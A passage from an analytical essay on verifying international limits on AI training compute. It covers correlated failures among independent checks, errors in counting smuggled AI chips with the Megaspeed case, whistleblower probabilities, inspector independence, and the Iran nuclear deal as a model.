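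Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a program that had already passed several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 such tests would be expected. In two tests, eight versions failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 where 2.33 would have been enough.

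The students had not copied one another. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers store numbers with limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in more than one order. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of the same mistakes as others.

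The programs in the experiment were at most about a thousand lines long, and nearly all the programmers were students with little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other programs. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the study, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

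Extra versions still helped on average in the experiment. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups, however, were considerably less reliable than some single versions. Combining checks usually helps, but the benefit in a particular case can be very different from the average.

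The cost of writing many versions of a program used to discourage people, but language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes a revival of experiments with this method. An inspection agency could now afford several versions of its monitoring software, but if one language model wrote them all, they might well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

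### Choosing methods that differ

Eckhardt and Lee's result assumes that both checks come from the same method, so that whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to cover methods that differ by design. If method A and method B each have their own difficulty for every violation, then

P(both fail) = mean of A × mean of B + covariance

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to miss the same violations. It is negative if the violations that are hard for A to detect are mostly easy for B, and the pair then misses fewer violations than independence would predict.

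Suppose, in the earlier example, that the 10% of violations that are hard for one method are different from the 10% that are hard for the other. Each method still misses 5% of its easy violations and 55% of its hard ones, so its average miss rate is still 0.10. The chance that both miss a violation falls from 0.0325 to 0.0075, which is lower than the 0.01 that independence gives.

Real checks can show this pattern. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. They trained some computer science students to find faults by reading the code and others to find them by testing the program, then analysed the results of 27 code readers and 36 testers.

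In one program, 81% of the readers but only 28% of the testers missed one of the faults. Another fault escaped 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers. From these rates, Littlewood and colleagues calculated how many faults different pairs of checks would miss in each program:

| Checks | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readings | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |
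| One of each | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

Testing was the weaker method in both programs, but one reading and one round of testing left fewer faults than two readings, even in Program 1, where the covariance was slightly positive. Each program had only eight faults, so the exact percentages mean little. Littlewood and colleagues noted in their 2001 review that a much weaker method, however different, may miss so many faults overall that repeating the better method would work best.

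Inspectors should therefore choose sources of evidence with different blind spots. Baker and colleagues aim for this with six verification layers that they call largely independent. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

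Some layers are more independent of one another than others. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on whether accomplices can lie convincingly. Both methods would therefore struggle to detect a violation that only a few loyal people know about. Hardware sensors do not rely on staff loyalty in the same way, so sensors and whistleblowers are less likely to miss the same violations than interviews and whistleblowers are. But Baker and colleagues expect opponents to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress. Until then, most of the redundancy would have to come from the layers that rely on people, whose effectiveness they call unclear.

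### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented to show the method. Suppose an actor hides enough chips for a forbidden run. The chip inventory misses them with probability 0.10, and human sources, such as whistleblowers and informants, miss them with probability 0.20. If the two fail independently, both miss the chips with probability 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02.

Now suppose there is a shared cause with a probability of 0.05, such as the secretive state agency described earlier, and that both figures already include it. When the shared cause is present, both sources miss. In the remaining 0.95 of cases, the inventory misses with probability 0.05 / 0.95, about 0.053, and the human sources miss with probability 0.15 / 0.95, about 0.158. The joint figure is therefore

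0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 × 0.158 ≈ 0.058

This is nearly three times the estimate that assumes independence, and most of it comes from the shared cause. The inventory and the human sources each miss as often as before, so an assessor who examined them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Whether the original figures include the shared cause makes a difference. If the assessor estimated 0.10 and 0.20 without thinking of secretive agencies, the shared cause comes on top of them, and the result is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.069. The size of the shared cause matters more. When both figures include it, the chance that both sources miss is:

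| Shared cause | Both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 |
| 0.02 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.058 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 |

The last row is the worst possible case. The two sources cannot both miss more often than the better one misses alone, so the joint figure cannot exceed 0.10, however dependent they are. An assessor who knows nothing about shared causes can still use this upper limit.

The calculation also assumes that a warning from either source is enough to trigger a response. If governments act only when both the inventory and the human sources point to a site, a violation gets through whenever either one misses it. With independent sources, the probability of that is 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.02 = 0.28, which is worse than relying on the inventory alone. A council that decides by consensus, like the one in the MIRI draft, may well want both kinds of evidence before it approves an inspection.

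### Ranking designs and predicting events

These probabilities would be difficult to measure for compute limits. An agency could ask a friendly team to hide test chips and see whether inspectors find them. To be 99% confident that both sources together miss no more than 2% of such cases, it would need to hide about 228 test sites and find every one. An agency cannot hide hundreds of data centres, whereas engineers can run thousands of simulated emergencies on a reactor's safety software. The test sites would also have to resemble the ones a real opponent would build.

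Experience with software suggests that good data would not settle the question either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that neither experiments nor subjective arguments can justify assuming that separate versions of a program fail independently at the very low failure rates required of life-critical systems. Compute limits do not need failure rates that low, but their designers have far less evidence.

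Opponents can also respond to the regime. If inspectors become good at finding large hidden sites, opponents may use smaller ones, so hard cases become more common and the average miss rate rises even if the inspectors' methods stay the same.

Comparisons between designs depend less on exact inputs. Littlewood and colleagues stress in their review that the software models can be used to tell which of two approaches is better on average, but not how reliable a particular system will be. An assessor can likewise use the model of the two sources to compare designs. If the shared cause has a probability of 0.05, halving that probability reduces the joint probability from 0.058 to about 0.033, while eliminating every miss that the inventory makes for separate reasons reduces it only to 0.05.

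Even a ranking can change with the inputs. If the shared cause has a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.05, halving it reduces the chance that both limits fail from 0.035 to about 0.025, while eliminating the inventory's separate misses reduces it to 0.02, so improving the inventory now helps more. An assessor should therefore vary the guesses over a plausible range and rely on a ranking only where it stays the same. Here, the ranking changes when the shared cause's probability is about 0.03, so the assessor would need to investigate that probability before recommending either improvement.

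## Checking the chip count that both limits use

Both limits in the MIRI draft depend on the chip registry, so its chip count is the first shared weakness to check. No complete registry of AI chips exists yet, but researchers, journalists and US officials have spent several years trying to count the Nvidia chips that reached China despite US export controls. Their work gives a rough idea of how wrong a count can be.

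### Building the count

Inspectors can start counting chips at the factory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three inputs: the silicon wafers that hold the processors, the high-bandwidth memory, and the packaging that joins the two. Few companies supply them, so inspectors could check one supplier's records against another's. If memory makers sold enough memory for more chips than the packaging plants reported finishing, some company is either holding unused memory or hiding finished chips.

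The method fails if a factory doesn't know who it is making chips for. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than three million advanced dies (processors not yet packaged) for Chinese AI projects, sometimes in violation of US rules.

Sales records also show who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates the number sold from company accounts, prices and analysts' figures, and a government could demand the invoices themselves. But an invoice identifies the first buyer, who may resell the chips or rent them out. Epoch AI notes in its data on chip ownership that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use. Inspectors enforcing a stock ceiling often need to identify only the chips' owner, while those enforcing a run cap also have to find out who is renting them.

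Customs records don't reliably show how many chips cross borders. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that the United States must import about 15% of the world's chip production, yet its official chip imports are only about 3% of the world total. Most of the rest arrive inside finished goods. Importers can also lie about what a shipment contains. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $13 million, that the shipper had declared as computer components, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026).

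Inspectors can count chips directly only at sites they know about. Lists of known data centres undercount chips because they leave out unknown sites. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that its figures for Chinese computing clusters cover only verified systems, so they are best read as lower bounds.

Serial numbers let an inspector check that the chips in a building are the ones on the list. Znews' *Mỹ điều tra chip của Nvidia*, a Vietnamese article relaying reporting by The Information, describes customers who copied serial numbers from servers with Nvidia chips onto other machines. In some cases smugglers changed the number in the server's operating system. Outer labels are even easier to change. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reports that US prosecutors allege one network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan".

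| Source | Main gap | Does the run cap rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | Orders under false names | Only through the registry |
| Sales records | Resale and rental | Partly, to trace who is training |
| Customs records | Chips inside other goods; false declarations | Only through the registry |
| Site inspections | Sites nobody has declared | Yes, the same visits check training |
| Serial numbers | Copied or altered numbers | Yes, to confirm that a run uses the approved chips |
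| On-chip location checks | Owners who disable or avoid them | Partly, if the same hardware reports chip use |

### How wrong counts have been

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent.

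Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways. The first started with cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged smuggling, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowered that total to account for claims that might be false and shipments that might not have arrived, then raised it to account for cases nobody had noticed. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely yearly sales and added an allowance for buyers who don't use those sellers. The first method gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the simulated results of the two.

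Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. Epoch AI's median guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that 25% of smuggling is detected, but its range is 10% to 80%. For the same known cases, a 10% rate implies eight times as many smuggled chips as an 80% rate.

Other estimates of smuggling are similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) gives a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Scher and colleagues put the number of smuggled H100s at between 100,000 and one million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because the ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one and Epoch AI's market estimate uses CNAS's assumptions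 about sellers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

Counting only documented cases gives much smaller totals. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months. It says these findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips that documents mention explicitly. Trade statistics suggest a far larger volume. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion in exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, such as different product categories, and Epoch AI says only that this one is consistent with smuggling.

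These figures count chips that escaped American export controls. They don't predict how many chips a treaty registry would miss, because many of those chips probably sit in ordinary Chinese data centres, where the Chinese government could find and declare them if it joined an agreement. But they do show that several hundred thousand chips can drop out of sellers' and exporters' records in about two years.

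Two cases make up nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total on Epoch AI's list. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China, and Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion did. The other case concerns Megaspeed, and the evidence for it is weaker.

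### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud computing company in Singapore. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed emerged in 2023 when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, set up an offshore unit. Epoch AI quotes press reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion or more, by November 2025. Nvidia visited its sites and catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 processors.

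The gap is 50,000 processors. Most of them were probably newer than the H100, so Epoch AI converts them to about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because the processors could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's range for the number diverted starts at zero.

The US Commerce and Justice departments confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026, which announced no charges against the company or its chief executive, Alice Huang. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion, and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents working with Singaporean law enforcement carried out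 an on-site check and interviewed Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list the same month, and the Justice Department then took the lead.

The claim that Megaspeed sent chips to China therefore remains an allegation, and the company says it obeys all laws. The New York Times has also reported that a Malaysian subsidiary kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. If the Times report is correct, the no-sell list did not stop these shipments, whether or not they were legal.

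Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also resigned over the case on 12 November and was out of the post for eleven days. He left after reports that he had had an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related, and that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, said investigators had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, but Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* says US intelligence had concluded she was a Chinese asset. The Chinese government denies it.

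Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026) reports that President Trump cited Blanche as saying the government has no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang. Nvidia's internal investigation was still going on. ITPro's *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as CEO* reports that the company has since formed a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer.

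Much of the evidence for the chip count came from Nvidia, which supplied the sales records, catalogued the processors on site and kept the no-sell list. None of these reports accuses Nvidia of falsifying anything, but a registry that took all three from the company would really have one source, not three. The Commerce Department's visit and the customs records are more useful as checks because Nvidia did not produce them.

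### Why the number missing matters more than the share

If 660,000 H100-equivalents are 3% of the world's stock, the whole stock at the end of 2025 was about 22 million. A registry that listed 99% of them would look very good by the standards of most official statistics, but it would still miss 220,000. The formula from the first section gives the time that missing chips need for a forbidden run if one actor can join them:

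| Missing H100-equivalents | Share of world stock | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 28 hours | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3 hours | 12 days |

The registry would have to be 99.995% complete to keep the number of missing chips below 1,000. The percentage alone is not enough to judge the registry, because the run cap is a fixed number of operations and does not grow with the world's stock. As factories make more chips, the same error rate leaves more of them unlisted, and a forbidden run takes less time.

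The table also shows why inspectors cannot find a hidden cluster by subtracting the declared chips from the number produced. If their estimate of production were off by 1%, the error would be 220,000 chips, more than twenty times the size of a cluster that can finish 10^26 FLOP in 117 days. Subtraction can reveal very large diversions, but to detect smaller ones inspectors have to find the site or track individual chips.

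Missing chips are less dangerous when many people hold a few each. Much of the Chinese grey market fits that description, and some sellers told reporters they moved dozens of chips a month. But one seller described a single order of 2,000 chips. If those were H100s, the buyer could perform 10^24 FLOP in about six days. An assessor therefore needs to estimate both the total number of missing chips and the largest number that one actor could have gathered. Even 1% of Epoch AI's figure of 660,000, joined in one place, would finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about six months.

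### How the MIRI draft would find existing chips

An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a search for clusters in order of size, starting with the biggest because they can break the run cap fastest and are the easiest to find. Authorities would begin monitoring all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, and those above 100 by the hundredth. The rest of the covered clusters would follow over two years.

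This order would bring most chips under monitoring quickly. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's AI computing power. The deadlines still leave time for violations. A cluster of just under 10,000 H100s could complete eight runs of 10^24 FLOP if it stayed hidden until the tenth day, and so could a cluster of just under 1,000 H100s if it stayed hidden until the hundredth day.

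Every owner of a covered cluster would have to report it. Authorities would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Governments could also buy chips, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings. They could buy broken chips too, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere.

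Scher and colleagues rate each search method by cluster size. Satellites work well for clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, because such sites have large buildings, electrical substations and a lot of waste heat. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them need 7 megawatts before cooling, while 1,000 need less than one. Inspectors might visit aluminium smelters, which use about as much power as very large data centres, to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, satellites and electricity data don't help, and the search depends on reports, sales records, the black market and informants.

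The ratings also depend on who is searching. Scher and colleagues consider interviews very useful to a government looking for private owners on its own territory, but only somewhat useful to foreign inspectors. They rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to see inside a state project, and somewhat useful to a government searching at home. Sting operations help only at home, since running them in another country would violate its sovereignty.

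The black market is the weak point in the chip count. When a front company buys chips and resells them, the sales records trace them only as far as that company. To declare smuggled chips, some owners would also have to admit to buying them illegally. An amnesty for past export violations would remove one reason not to declare them, but the draft doesn't propose this.

### Would new production make old chips irrelevant?

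Missing chips are still worth tracking even though chips improve so quickly that the missing ones will soon be a tiny part of the total, because they can do as much computation as before. If 100,000 H100-equivalents are missing and the world's stock doubles to 44 million, the missing share drops from about 0.5% to about 0.2%, but those chips can still complete 10^26 FLOP in 12 days.

China could make many more AI chips even as its output shrinks relative to Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tests very generous assumptions about Huawei, with output rising from 800,000 AI chips in 2025 to four million in 2027. Huawei's computing output would still fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. That would reassure someone worried about who leads the AI industry, but anyone enforcing a cap on training runs would have five times as many Huawei chips a year to track.

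Hidden chips wear out, but this would help inspectors only slowly. If 10% of a hidden stock of 10,000 H100s failed each year and the owner could not replace them, about 6,600 would be left after four years, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take 178 days instead of 117.

The objection is stronger where new chips go unrecorded. If 1% of four million new chips disappeared in a year, 40,000 would join the hidden stock, and the new hidden chips would soon matter more than the old ones. But this is a reason to monitor factories as well as search for existing chips, since even a perfect search would otherwise be out of date within a year or two. If factories were monitored, the chips that the search missed would be the main source of hidden clusters for as long as they kept working.

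### Checking location from inside the chip

The time a chip takes to reply to a server can help to prove where the chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server measures the delay, which includes the signal's trip there and back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out mainland China. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but not nearer, unless someone extracts the key and answers from another machine.

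US lawmakers have tried to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require location verification on export-controlled AI chips and make exporters report evidence of diversion. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software can help honest owners find stolen chips, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers won't.

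Scher and colleagues see location checks through firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, as a supplement to other methods. They suggest bundling the checks with security updates so that owners have a reason to install them. Even then, they expect the checks to work mainly against individuals and companies rather than states.

Location checks could also give the registry and the run cap the same weakness as Aguirre's two caps, if one protected part of the chip reported both its location and what it was computing. Monitoring chip use with a different device would keep the two checks separate, but it would cost more.

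A location check finds only the chips that respond. When a chip stops responding, it may have broken, its owner may have switched it off, or someone may have moved it to a hidden site. Inspectors would need to visit a sample of the unresponsive chips to learn which explanation is most common.

### Signs that a count is failing

A buyer with more chips than it can use is one warning sign that is visible before anyone finds a hidden site. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors said that the front company lacked the capacity to store or use the huge number of servers it was buying. Inspectors can test for this by comparing each owner's chips with the floor space and electricity at its sites.

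Risk ratings don't help inspectors choose whom to check if every buyer gets the same one. Dhar reports that Nvidia and AMD described the risk of diversion as low in every application to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies in 2026. One application covered more than 40,000 chips for a company with ties to Megaspeed. Many named possible installers, and New York Times reporters who visited the Chinese offices of two of these firms found them empty.

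Inspectors should also look for serial numbers that appear in two places, import and export records that increasingly disagree, and groups of chips that stop reporting at the same time. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. If that premium shrinks while the rules and legal supply stay the same, more chips are probably being smuggled.

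If journalists and whistleblowers keep finding missing chips at sites that inspectors passed over, the agency's own searches are weak. A year without discoveries is harder to interpret, because an agency that barely looks will also find nothing. CNAS points out that the US bureau responsible for chip export controls has taken on more duties while its enforcement budget has fallen in real terms. An agency should therefore publish how many random checks it made alongside what it found.

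When several of these signs appear together, inspectors should recalculate breakout times using the upper estimate of missing chips. With Epoch AI's figures, they would assume 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 660,000 until a new search lowered the estimate.

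## Checking the people and inspectors behind both limits

A seller who leaves a customer out of the sales records, or an inspector who signs off an incomplete list, can make the chip registry's count wrong however good the counting method is. Often the same people also judge whether a training run stays within the run cap, so an assessor needs to know which of them could defeat both limits by lying or keeping quiet.

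### Roles that serve both limits

Six groups matter most, and four of them serve both limits.

| Role | What the stock ceiling needs from them | What the run cap needs from them | Serves both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Complete sales records | An accurate registry, indirectly | Mostly the ceiling |
| Site operators | A true list of the chips on site | True records of the work those chips did | Yes |
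| Developers | Declaration of any chips they own | True code, data and FLOP estimates | Mostly the cap |
| Auditors | Checks of purchases against stock | Checks of recorded computing use | Yes, if one firm does both |
| Inspectors | Counts and visits | Approval and monitoring of runs | Yes |
| Host government | Access, and prosecution of hidden owners | Access, and prosecution of forbidden runs | Yes |

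One organisation can fill several roles. Google designs AI chips, runs them in its own data centres and trains models on them, so the same management is responsible for the table's seller, operator and developer roles. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia both supplied the sales records and counted the processors. An assessor should therefore list the organisations that would fill each role and check whether any appear more than once.

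A corrupt inspector may compromise only the inspections he or she carries out, but a corrupt head of the inspectorate could reassign honest inspectors and bury their reports. This is a reason to worry about the MIRI draft, which puts one person in charge of both divisions.

### Collusion inside a company and collusion directed by a state

Suppose a company can commit a violation only if a chip supplier, a data-centre operator and an outside auditor all stay silent. If each would do so one time in ten (an invented figure), and they decide separately, all three stay silent one time in a thousand. The company can improve its odds by using subsidiaries, but it cannot order the police, the courts or foreign inspectors to go along, and an employee who objects can turn to any of them.

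A government has far more control over auditors and inspectors than a company does. It licenses the auditors, runs the customs service, decides whether inspectors get visas, and can classify a project so that talking about it becomes a crime. So the chance that everyone stays silent is close to the chance that the government orders it. If that chance is one in twenty, it is fifty times the company's figure, and adding a fourth domestic auditor would not change it.

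Only people whom a state does not control can add protection against it, such as foreign suppliers, inspectors who answer to other governments, foreign intelligence services, and former staff who have left the country. An assessor should estimate joint failure separately for companies and for states, and count only these outsiders in the estimate for states.

In some cases that fall in between, a government might never order a violation but discourage prosecutors from looking closely at a favoured company. Employees would still each decide whether to speak up, but those who did would have nobody in their own country to report to.

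### Whistleblowing as evidence

Baker and colleagues base the human part of their verification scheme on the difficulty large groups have in keeping secrets. By their account, almost any forbidden training run would have witnesses among AI engineers and the officials who ordered it, and the staff who manage the cluster might also notice a run on declared chips. A hidden data centre would have many more witnesses, including builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and electricity, and the finance and legal staff who handled the purchases. These extra witnesses partly make up for the absence of inspectors there.

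If n people know about a violation, and each independently reports it with probability p, then

P(at least one report) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person independently reports with probability p, the chance that all n people stay silent is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one report is 1% for ten people and 63% for a thousand.

Published contributor lists give a rough idea of how many people could report an illegal training run (n). Baker and colleagues counted 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each person independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting (p), the chance of at least one report would be 25%, 41% and 71%, respectively. The lists leave out most data-centre and supplier staff, but they include people who worked on one small part and might not notice that the whole run was illegal.

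A cluster of sixteen chips may need only a handful of people, so whistleblowing is weakest against the smallest hidden clusters, which satellites and electricity records also miss. Automation could reduce the number of witnesses to large projects too. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain even if AI systems take over the engineering, because data centres need builders and maintenance staff and organisations need leaders. They also suggest that rules could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. Anyone who removed that training would be another possible witness.

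A report is much stronger evidence than silence. Suppose inspectors put the chance of a violation at a site at 5%. If a thousand people there would know of one and nobody reports it, the formula lowers the chance to about 1.9%. If only ten people would know, it lowers the chance only to 4.95%. The value of a report depends on how often people make false ones. If a compliant site with a thousand staff produced a false report 5% of the time, one report would raise the chance of a violation from 5% to about 40%. That is far from proof but easily justifies a visit, especially if the report includes something inspectors can check, such as an address.

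### Shared loyalty and fear

The formula holds only if people decide independently, and colleagues often don't. They may all believe in the project, or all fear the same security service. The table shows how much this matters. In every column, the average person reports with probability 0.1%. In the third column, half of all projects have nobody who would report, and each person on the other half reports with probability 0.2%. In the last column, nine projects in ten have nobody who would report, and each person on the remaining one reports with probability 1%.

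| People who know | All projects alike | Half the projects silent | Nine in ten silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

With ten people, the dependence makes no visible difference. With a thousand, it can cut the chance of a report from 63% to 10%, and adding more witnesses then barely raises that chance. Eckhardt and Lee's result for software versions comes from the same mechanism. An agency that surveyed only the average willingness to report could not determine which column applied to it.

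Projects that produce no leaks are also unlikely to be a random sample. Baker and colleagues warn that a government planning a violation could restrict the work to a small group of well-vetted people under surveillance. Leaks from commercial AI companies are therefore weak evidence of how often people inside a secret state project would speak out.

### How whistleblower programmes have performed

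The best-documented whistleblower programmes deal with fraud. Baker and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, which awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Each award is 10% to 30% of the fines that the tip helped to bring in, so those fines came to at least $2 billion. The programme clearly produces useful reports, but these figures cannot be used to estimate p because they count only the cases in which someone spoke. The programme also involves a government paying people to report on companies, whereas a person inside a state-run violation would be reporting on the government itself.

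People have sometimes exposed state projects as well. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, some of the group's claims later proved accurate. Baker and colleagues add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work. The few known successes show that such reports are possible, but nobody knows how many similar projects stayed secret.

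Governments still pay for this kind of evidence. In November 2026, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reported that the US State Department had offered $20 million and possible relocation to people with information about Iran's nuclear work. The record in the AI industry is thin and partly discouraging. Baker and colleagues cite 2024 reporting that a leading company had suppressed whistleblowers.

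### Protecting witnesses and inspectors

An agency cannot choose how many people work on a secret project, but it can try to raise p, the chance that each of them reports it. At p = 0.1%, a 90% chance of at least one report requires about 2,300 witnesses. At p = 1%, 230 are enough.

An employee who has to seek out an inspector is easy to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to an office the inspectors control, for visits of equal length, so that nobody stands out. Companies such as the chip manufacturer TSMC have around 100,000 employees, so the visits would have to focus on the people most likely to know something. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the employer had sent the right people, for instance by checking their names against published research. Any impostor the employer sent could reveal the deception.

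Many employees don't know enough to recognise a violation. Someone who wrote part of the training code may not know what total the company declared. Baker and colleagues would let staff compare the company's declarations with what they know of their own work, on a supervised computer whose screen neither the employer nor the inspectors can see. The parties would agree beforehand which questions inspectors may ask, which would also protect trade secrets. Employees would receive rewards only after someone had independently confirmed their claims, since rewarding unconfirmed claims would encourage false accusations. For people in authoritarian states, an offer of asylum may matter more than money.

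Inspectors need protection from pressure too. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work on site beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the equipment by hand. Daily contact would help inspectors notice unusual activity, but the longer they stay at one site, the more they may sympathise with its staff. Rotating them regularly would limit this. Inspectors would have access to both the hardware and the research, which saves effort but makes both limits depend on the same people. An agency could partly separate the two checks by sending different people to count chips and to review training runs, and by having them report to different managers.

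### The 2015 Iran nuclear deal

No agreement has yet limited computing power, but the Iran nuclear deal capped several quantities that together set a breakout time and had a single inspectorate check them all. In the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), concluded in July 2015 with six powers including the United States and China, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions.

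The deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment. Centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed to raise the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use fuel below 5%, and weapons need about 90%. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance*, Iran could keep 6,104 centrifuges for ten years and enrich with 5,060 of them. More than 13,000 others went into storage under IAEA monitoring. For 15 years Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium.

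The three caps worked together because breakout time depends on all of them. Uranium that Iran has already enriched leaves its centrifuges less work to do, especially if the enrichment level is high. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts 300 kilograms at about a quarter of what one weapon would require after further enrichment. With all three caps in place, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015). Estimates before the deal were two to three months.

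The centrifuge cap resembles a limit on AI chip stocks, since both limit how fast an actor could break out. The enrichment cap resembles a limit on training runs, since both limit how far the work may go. The uranium stockpile has no exact counterpart in AI, although a partly trained model also stores work already done.

### What the inspectors could no longer see

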